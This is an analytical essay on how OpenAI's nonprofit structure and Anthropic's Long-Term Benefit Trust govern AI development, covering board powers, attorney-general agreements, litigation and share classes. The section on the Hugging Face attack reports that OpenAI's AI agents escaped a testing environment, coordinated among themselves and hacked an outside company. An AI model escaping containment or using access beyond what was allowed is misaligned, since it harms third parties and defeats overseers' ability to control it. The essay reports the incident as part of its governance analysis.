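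In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then wrote to its oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argue that people working on safety see risks before anyone else and need to discuss them freely with outside experts. OpenAI later said there had been a bigger breach of trust but did not explain it, so the case does not prove that the company punished the researchers for their views. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the firings as evidence against self-policing. SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not protect every conversation with an outside research group.

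Law therefore replaces structure best where outsiders can check what a company did, such as whether it published a report or waited 60 days. Where regulators depend on the company's judgment and candour, it matters who runs the company and what they gain from a release. Directors without shares have less reason to hide a bad test result. A statute could require every large developer to have such directors and require them to sign its risk reports.

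Directors would still need to find out what the company had done. In an interview with Swiss public radio SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, Toner recalls learning from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, even though she was on its board. She says she later voted to dismiss Sam Altman because the directors were not getting the information they needed and could no longer trust him. She proposes requiring companies to disclose their decisions and risks, and letting independent auditors check whether they do what they claim.

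## Whether a structure holds when it costs money: OpenAI

OpenAI has had three legal structures since 2015, and in 2024 it tried to adopt another. The three it has used all gave a nonprofit board power over the business. The best evidence available on whether such a structure holds is what happened each time that power interfered with raising or making money.

### From charity to capped profits

OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. They told the US tax authority that OpenAI would develop AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to the Associated Press article *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. The nonprofit structure was consistent with this promise, since nobody could own shares in OpenAI or take its surplus.

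The same rules stopped OpenAI from selling shares to pay for computing power. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) later said it had adapted its structure because of intense competition from companies focused on private gain. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, also seems to have accepted the need for outside money. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that he agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm with major investors.

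OpenAI created that arm in 2019. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit would receive everything above the cap. The nonprofit's board managed the business and had to put the mission first. It also kept the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. These details come from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that includes a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups.

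The structure was strong on paper, but the nonprofit's own activity shrank as the business grew. Its reported spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, warns that tax forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI was serving its mission. Most of the work had probably moved to the new subsidiary. Even so, a board that has hardly any staff of its own and oversees a fast-growing company has to rely on what the company tells it.

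### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. The rules allowed the directors to do this without the consent of investors, who had no vote, or of Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, which fits Helen Toner's later account that directors could not get the information they needed.

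The directors could not make the dismissal last. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) recounts.

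The directors backed down without any court or shareholder vote overruling them, because the nonprofit had a legal right to direct the company but could not make its researchers stay or its investors keep funding it. If the staff had left, the directors would have had little left to govern, and the staff might have continued the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them. Backing down may even have been better for the mission.

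Many employees also stood to lose money, because part of their pay was a stake in the company. Steward-ownership takes the profit away from the people who vote, but OpenAI's directors faced opposition from people who had a lot of money at stake and no vote. One episode doesn't prove that nonprofit boards can never dismiss a popular chief executive. These directors explained their reasons badly, and a board that had shown its staff solid evidence might have kept more of their support. But if a board can use its power of dismissal only when it is skilful and well prepared, that power is weaker than it looks in a charter.

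### The plan to end nonprofit control

In September 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI intended to move its core business out of the nonprofit's control (The Markup, 2025). OpenAI published its plan that December. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no special power over it, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

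The nonprofit's directors could vote for this plan, but they could not dispose of charitable assets as they liked. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had announced its plan, and hired outside lawyers and financial advisers to examine it. The board and shareholders of an ordinary corporation could have rewritten its purpose without asking either office.

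In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). It argued that OpenAI's nonprofit had failed to protect its charitable assets from being diverted to private profit. On 5 May, OpenAI dropped the plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

Jennings's office credits the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Taylor (2025) similarly writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI made several changes because of its discussions with them and was better for it. But the officials may not deserve all the credit. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a takeover by Musk. A nonprofit that appoints the whole board protects the company's leaders from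 a hostile buyer as well as the mission, so the leaders had their own reason to keep nonprofit control.

OpenAI still removed the caps on investors' returns after the reversal. It argued that caps had made sense when a single AGI project might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies", as quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. But more competition is a reason to expect smaller profits, and with smaller profits the caps would rarely have applied and would have cost investors little. OpenAI needed to remove them only if investors thought their returns might reach the caps.

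The revised plan could still go ahead only if neither office objected, and they used the review to raise other concerns. According to a law-firm note by Singer, Stempson and colleagues (2025), in September 2025 they met OpenAI and wrote to its board about chatbot conversations with children, pointing out that the plan was still under review.

### What the attorneys general won

OpenAI completed the change, which it calls a recapitalisation, on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation then held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The comparison below is based on Not For Private Gain's.

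| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | The nonprofit manages it | The PBC's own board | The foundation appoints the PBC's board |
| When the mission outranks profit | Always | Never | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | Only through its safety powers and appointments |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of the equity and all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | $130 billion in shares, and a warrant for more |

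The $30 billion figure was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, the same percentages would have been worth $45–95 billion, so the nonprofit ended up with at least $35 billion more than it might have. But it gave up its claim to all profit above the caps. Nobody outside OpenAI can put a value on that claim, because the company has not published the details of the caps.

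The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware secured nearly identical ones. The foundation has 26% of the shares, but a special class of stock, called Class N, gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The foundation can also remove them, and the company needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the business or create new shares that vote on directors.

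Other shareholders cannot appoint directors, but a two-thirds vote of all the shares can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation voted its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support the removal. With the shareholdings of October 2025, that was impossible without Microsoft's votes. New share issues will weaken this protection. If the foundation's stake fell to 15%, 78% of the other shares would be enough.

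The most unusual term requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", whereas an ordinary PBC's directors would balance those interests against the mission. OpenAI's directors do balance them on every other subject, so a lot depends on how they classify a decision. Suppose a rival is about to launch a product and OpenAI must choose between releasing its own model now and testing it for another two months. If this is a safety decision, the directors have to ignore the lost sales. If they conclude that the model has passed its tests and only the launch date is left to settle, they can take those sales into account. OpenAI has not explained publicly how it separates safety decisions from others, according to a later update by Not For Private Gain (2026).

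The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys its models. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract effectively gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety decisions, but the board resolution defining its powers is not public. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.

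All the other foundation directors sat on both boards when the agreement took effect. OpenAI says this avoids "fragmented governance". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. The foundation is also supposed to replace the company's board members if they make a reckless decision, but most of the directors voting on that would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

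To address the overlap, the attorneys general required the foundation to have, within a year, one more director who does not sit on the company's board. They also required directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their separate duties. The company's own compliance officer helps to provide this training.

Both offices also gained a continuing role. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. An attorney general who objected would have no veto and would probably have to ask a court to intervene, with three weeks to prepare. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's consent.

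### Musk v. Altman

Musk had sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024, arguing that they had enriched themselves from a charity he helped fund. He sought as much as $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. OpenAI replied that his donations had no conditions and that he was trying to damage a competitor of his company, xAI.

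On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. According to the verdict form described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), the jury never reached the question of whether OpenAI had misused charitable assets. Musk announced an appeal, and an antitrust part of the case remained undecided.

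The ruling neither clears nor condemns OpenAI. A very wealthy founding donor spent two years in court without getting an answer on the main question, which illustrates how little a private lawsuit can do to protect a charity.

Kolter told the court that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that nobody had resisted. This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI releases, though it doesn't show how long the delays were or what they cost. The lack of resistance may mean that the committee is well respected, or that it has not yet asked for anything expensive.

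Taylor, who chairs both boards, was less encouraging when asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He described it as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The foundation isn't expected to run its own laboratory, but the agreement gave it the power to halt a release because the company has a financial interest in not halting one.

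### The Hugging Face attack and a second separate director

Two months after the trial, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's update describes earlier warnings. Agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to one of OpenAI's tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI patched it and resumed testing. About 700 agents then took part in the attack. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

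These were safety decisions, in which the directors may consider only the mission. The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could have acted. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing its investigation. The company also says its September pause in training significantly hurt its competitive position, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. But the pause followed the attack, so it is weak evidence that the structure would have stopped the tests in June.

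In July, the OpenAI Foundation added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The separate director, Paul Christiano, joined on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. The foundation announced that he would join the safety committee and observe the company's board without a vote.

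California's text calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit) to serve only on the foundation's board, which could be read as requiring someone to give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI instead brought in an outsider, Christiano. That clearly satisfies Delaware's wording, and OpenAI's critics accept that it met the requirement. Christiano probably strengthens the committee more than a reshuffle would have. He and Kolter are two of the foundation board's eleven members, and the other nine also sit on the company's board.

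### The campaigners' report card

Campaigners published an *OpenAI Report Card* for the agreement's first anniversary. They had written to Bonta in May to complain about the board. They argue that it was never realistic to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Their claims vary in accuracy.

Their count of two separate directors out of eleven is right, but their claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission is only partly right. OpenAI did drop the word "safely" from its mission statement, as Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. But the agreement preserved the version in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which is the one with legal force, and added a rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions.

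They also exaggerate when they write that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. By their own account, the closures took place over about two years, and two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the agreement existed. Their claim that the Preparedness team closed just before the Hugging Face attack is still a serious charge.

The agreement obliges the company to supply, free of charge, whatever people and resources the foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. It does not require the foundation to staff its safety committee properly, as the campaigners say it does. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, but if the committee is short of help, the foundation already has the power to demand it.

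The section on conflicts of interest is the most troubling. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo personally held shares. Citing evidence from the Musk case, the campaigners put Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. They call this self-dealing, though no court has found that it was, and owning shares in a supplier does not prove that anyone chose it for that reason. But the agreement requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent and lets the company's board judge who qualifies, so directors with conflicts help decide whether those conflicts count against independence.

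### A foundation with $167 billion

On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported that the foundation had become the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes passages from the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It started that year with about $14 million.

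The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, a tiny fraction of its assets, but it had received its shares only in late October. Its March 2026 pledge to spend $1 billion over the following year is a better comparison, at about 0.6% of $167 billion. A private foundation would generally have to distribute around 5%, or more than $8 billion, but the OpenAI Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Ellen Aprill of UCLA explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* It has also promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI, without giving a date.

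This wealth changes the foundation's incentives as an overseer. The pre-2025 nonprofit would have gained enormously if the business had earned more than the caps allowed, but it had little to gain from ordinary growth. The foundation now profits from every rise in the share price, and its warrant is worth something only if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this will bias the safety committee towards speed. OpenAI presents the same link as a strength, because a more successful company will pay for more cures and safety research. Both effects are real. The directors cannot keep the money for themselves, but a director who wants to fund medical research has a respectable reason to approve a profitable model.

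### Did the nonprofit form make a difference?

Critics of structural governance can point to a consistent pattern at OpenAI. In 2023 the directors used their strongest power, dismissing the chief executive, but he was reinstated after employees threatened to leave. In 2025, when OpenAI needed capital, it removed its caps on investors' returns. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment, according to Bizz Buzz. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors, which costs investors nothing unless it is used, but lost the right to keep AGI off the market.

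Defenders of the nonprofit form can reply that it made the negotiation possible. The December 2024 plan would have left the company without a rule putting the mission first or a committee that could stop a release. Two elected officials got both into the final deal, and they could do so only because OpenAI was a charity.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing it of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the foundation as a defendant alongside the company, but it cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which California can use against any business. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who has no special agreement with OpenAI, also joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers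 about the breach. OpenAI told the Associated Press (2026) that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

Officials can therefore punish a developer for harm without a nonprofit, but they needed one to intervene before any harm had happened and to put a rule about directors' duties into a private company's charter. The nonprofit form was useful in a slow, formal transaction that required lawyers, valuations and official review, but of little use in November 2023, when the staff could decide the outcome over a weekend.

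The attorneys general, who supervise charities, accepted terms that left the nonprofit with less control of the business than it had before. No one knows whether its remaining powers would survive another dispute, and the nonprofit is unlikely to start one because nine of eleven directors sit on both boards.

A stock market listing could still test these protections. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, according to Inside Philanthropy. The foundation keeps control only while it holds its Class N shares, which its own board can give up. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers and the committee's contract will survive a listing. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, Teri Olle of Economic Security California, part of a coalition of OpenAI's critics, has asked Bonta to reopen the agreement.

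## Who can overrule the stewards: Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders all left OpenAI to start the company, and they chose a different kind of steward for it. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no claim on the company's profits, and none of its trustees sits on the company's board.

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he told all of them it could not. His answer was good news for investors, but a structure that prevents the stewards from suddenly rebelling must also limit their power.

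### The 2023 design

Anthropic based its case for the trust on externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction that fall on people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with an AI developer, but the general public has no contract with the developer and so cannot charge for the risks the public bears. Anthropic's PBC status lets directors consider the public, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. The company therefore set out to create "a different kind of stockholder" who would use a stockholder's powers on the public's behalf.

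Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* as a Delaware purpose trust. It shares the company's purpose of combining profit with developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let them elect one of the company's five directors, then two and eventually three. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. The trust also receives advance notice of some major decisions, such as five days' warning before anyone transfers stock carrying half or more of the votes.

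Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. The trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, but must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Morley and his co-authors compare this process to the way a nonprofit hospital's board renews itself. The short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who does nothing or one who causes trouble.

The trustees can ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

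The designers gave the right to enforce the trust to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. These are largely the people the trust is supposed to restrain. Stockholders who think the trustees are too cautious may therefore be able to sue them, but members of the public have no such right if they think the trustees are too lax.

For three years, outsiders could not verify much of this because Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, pointed to a second unpublished document, a voting agreement that might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Anthropic's stock market filing disclosed more. Its 33 exhibits include the trust agreement and an agreement among the founders, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*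 (Rijo, 2026). The trustees' discussions and their advice to the company remain private.

### Five classes of stock

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, the trust elects most of the board and the founders control almost everything else that stockholders decide.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
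|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |
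| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |

Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes when they sell shares to the public. Of the 31 tech companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It is much less common for founders with majority control to let someone else choose most of the directors.

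Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are split in proportion to the Class A votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. If four founders left, the other three would still control 50.1% of the general votes, and any two of them could decide how to cast those votes.

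The filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Class F share is consistent with stewardship in one respect, because it pays nothing, but the founders also own ordinary shares.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder, including some options. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, so each founder has roughly 1.4%. At Anthropic's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is about $21 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If delaying a model reduced the company's value by 1%, a founder would lose about $210 million on paper, or about $40 million after the donations. The pledge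 greatly weakens the founders' financial motive, but the trustees have no such motive because they own no shares.

Once the founders' share has disappeared, Class A stockholders will decide the seats that the founders control now. At that point, the board will also divide into three groups of similar size, with each director serving for three years, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies used to adopt staggered terms like these to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to wait for several elections to replace a board.

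The trust's share does not expire. Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the filing, concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would mean it gains full power only after the people it was created to oversee have gone.

### A vote on delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready to sell, and the directors elected by the trust want three more months of safety tests. The trust cannot order the delay. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, because it can act only through the directors it elects. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and another executive normally decide what to release, so a director who disagreed would have to raise it with the board.

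Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust fills four of the board's seven seats. Stockholders will elect the other three directors in a general vote that the founders control. Those three directors might, for example, want to launch at once.

| Situation | For delay | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors want the delay | 4 | 3 | Anthropic delays the model |
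| One trust director sides with management | 3 | 4 | Anthropic releases it |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides, if the tie rule from before the listing still applies |
| One seat is empty, but one founder on the board wants the delay | 4 | 2 | Anthropic delays the model |

A seat held by one of the trust's directors has already sat empty for months. Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. That majority ended 38 days later, on 22 May, when one of those directors, Jay Kreps, stepped down. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him, according to loops. For at least four months after he left, the trust's directors held three of the six occupied seats, under a charter that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The prospectus gives the trust a majority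 of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats.

Press accounts say the trust nominates a candidate for the fourth seat but needs a committee's consent, and Mowshowitz likewise calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. If so, the trust can be sure of only three directors. It could remove a fourth who voted with management, but if the committee then rejected every replacement, the board would again be split three against three.

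Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require its nominating and governance committee to be independent. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. If this is the committee whose consent the trust needs, she will help decide who casts the deciding vote.

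Even four loyal directors would not have to choose the delay. Unlike OpenAI's directors, they must weigh stockholders' financial interests even in safety decisions, so a director who votes to launch because rivals are catching up has probably broken no rule. The trust's remedy is to choose a different director, but the model may already be on sale by then.

### Who can take the trust's powers away

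The trust's designers deliberately gave stockholders a way to overrule the trustees. Morley and his co-authors describe three routes for changing the trust or its rights. The trustees can agree a change with the stockholders. They could also agree one with the company's directors, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises over time. The lawyers call this last route a "failsafe" that protects stockholders.

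People who read Anthropic's charter could not find the failsafe in it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, concluded that the Class T stock would exist until the trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not disempower the trust before then. The charter did contain very high voting thresholds. From a year after the trust reached its full power, one option required 85% of the general votes. The other required three-quarters of the founders' voting common stock, half of the first investors' preferred stock and three-quarters of the remaining voting preferred stock. But loops, who read a version from September 2026, found that converting the trust's share required the trust's consent as well as a stockholder supermajority.

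These accounts can all be right. The charter sets out what the Class T share can do, while the trust agreement governs the trustees who hold it. If stockholders can change the trust agreement, they can weaken the trust without amending the charter. Similarly, loops inferred that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

The listing creates two classes of stock that the older charter did not have, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. His reading is the better guide to the listed company, since loops expected Anthropic to amend its charter again before selling shares. The employees would vote through their Class E stock, which gives them a say on only a few matters. Mowshowitz says an employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares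 they have pledged to charity. Employees who join a competitor lose the stock, according to Rijo, and the class expires when the founders' share does.

The listing makes the trust safer from outside investors, but not from the founders. Fortune described the failsafe in June as a kill switch for investors. Once the founders have 50.1% of the general votes, however, outside investors will have at most 49.9% and cannot reach even a simple majority without them. If the old 85% threshold applied to the new general votes, the founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

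Giving employees a say could help either the founders or the trust. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 without having a vote. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they might face a similar revolt from employees who could also legally overrule the trust. But if the founders need the employees' support, employees who have more trust in the trustees could refuse to give it. Votes based on charitable pledges probably favour people who care about more than the share price, though those people may also be especially loyal to the founders who hired them.

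### The designers' defence

The designers of Anthropic's trust called it an experiment and never claimed that it was unbreakable. They said they were not ready to hold it up as an example for others. Nobody had tried this arrangement before, and they wanted to be able to correct mistakes without making the trust easy to abolish. They compromised by raising the required majority over time, because they expected to learn more about the structure as the decisions became more dangerous.

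Anthropic also expected the trust to intervene rarely. In its account, safety and commercial success usually support each other, since safety research depends on frontier models and the money to build them. The trust was meant for extreme cases. For example, it was meant to give the company's leaders a reason to check a model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first. On this view, a trust that rarely intervenes may be working well, because directors who know that the trustees can replace them may take more care without being threatened.

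There is a reasonable case for the founders' share too. The Straits Times points out that it spreads control among seven people, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. The seven have stayed together for more than five years. Without their share, whoever bought the most Class A stock could decide who fills the three seats that the trust does not. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that a few people's judgment may shape Anthropic's models for years.

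The argument about takeovers justifies giving those votes to somebody other than investors, but not to the founders in particular. The trust itself or a second independent body could have held the 50.1%. The founders know the company better than any outsider, but they also manage it or work in it, and the usual reason for having a board is that managers should not be the only judges of their own decisions.

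### What critics say about the trustees

A reader's comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, distinguishes governance that is ineffective by design from governance that looks sound on paper but fails in practice. The objection that the trust can be overruled is about design, while most of the other criticism is about practice.

Critics say the trust was slow to use its power. It reached a majority within the four years Anthropic had promised, but under the older charter the deadline could come sooner, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. TIME reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year. Unless the board took a long time to make that determination, the trust was probably entitled to a majority by early 2025, more than a year before it had one.

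Outsiders also struggled to tell which directors the trust had chosen. When Chris Liddell joined the board in February 2026, Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the trust had appointed him. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, first concluded that it must have, then changed his mind. Later, loops worked out by elimination that the trust had appointed Liddell. Outsiders cannot judge whether a company's stewards choose good directors if they have to guess which directors the stewards chose.

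The trustees' expertise is another concern. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Only one of the five remains, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, joined later, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke followed in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had become a trustee, but he was not on Kingston's list a few months later. The latest appointment, reported in October, was the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026). The fifth seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

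Between them, the trustees know a good deal about security, economics and advising governments on science. Kingston worries that none of them specialises in keeping AI systems under human control, although he notes that Bernanke endorsed a book warning about the danger of losing that control. Mowshowitz similarly says the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. The trustees have to choose directors who can evaluate a model or who know when to doubt the company's own evaluation, but they don't have to be able to evaluate one themselves. The trust's choices for the board include Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan works in a heavily regulated industry where companies must test products before selling them. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

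There is no public example of the trust removing a director or forcing management to change course. This is weak evidence that the trust has no influence, because Anthropic says it also gives private advice, and if the company took that advice there would be no dispute to report. But it is not evidence that the trust would resist management in a disagreement, either. OpenAI's safety committee has at least told a court that it twice asked for a model to be delayed. The trust would be easier to assess if it published a short annual account of its requests to the company and whether the company agreed to them.

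### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026, the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and labelled it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors. Mark Goyder credited Anthropic's refusal to its legal structure.

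It is hard to credit the trust with the refusal, because its directors became a majority of the board only in April, about seven weeks after the confrontation. In February they held at most half the occupied seats, so they could not have forced the refusal on unwilling executives. The founders also supported the refusal, and Dario Amodei defended it in public.

The structure might still have helped by keeping investors from interfering. Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected only one director, so investors who wanted to settle could not simply have replaced the board. If investors had pressed for a settlement and failed, that would be evidence that the structure made a difference, but there is no public sign that they tried. Refusing may also have had commercial benefits, since it appealed to some customers and to the researchers Anthropic wants to hire.

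Ownership rules are also a poor defence against this kind of pressure. They can stop somebody from buying control of a company, but a government can apply pressure without buying control, by cancelling contracts, issuing orders and frightening off other customers. At most, a structure can put people in charge who are willing to accept those consequences and ensure that nobody can remove them quickly.

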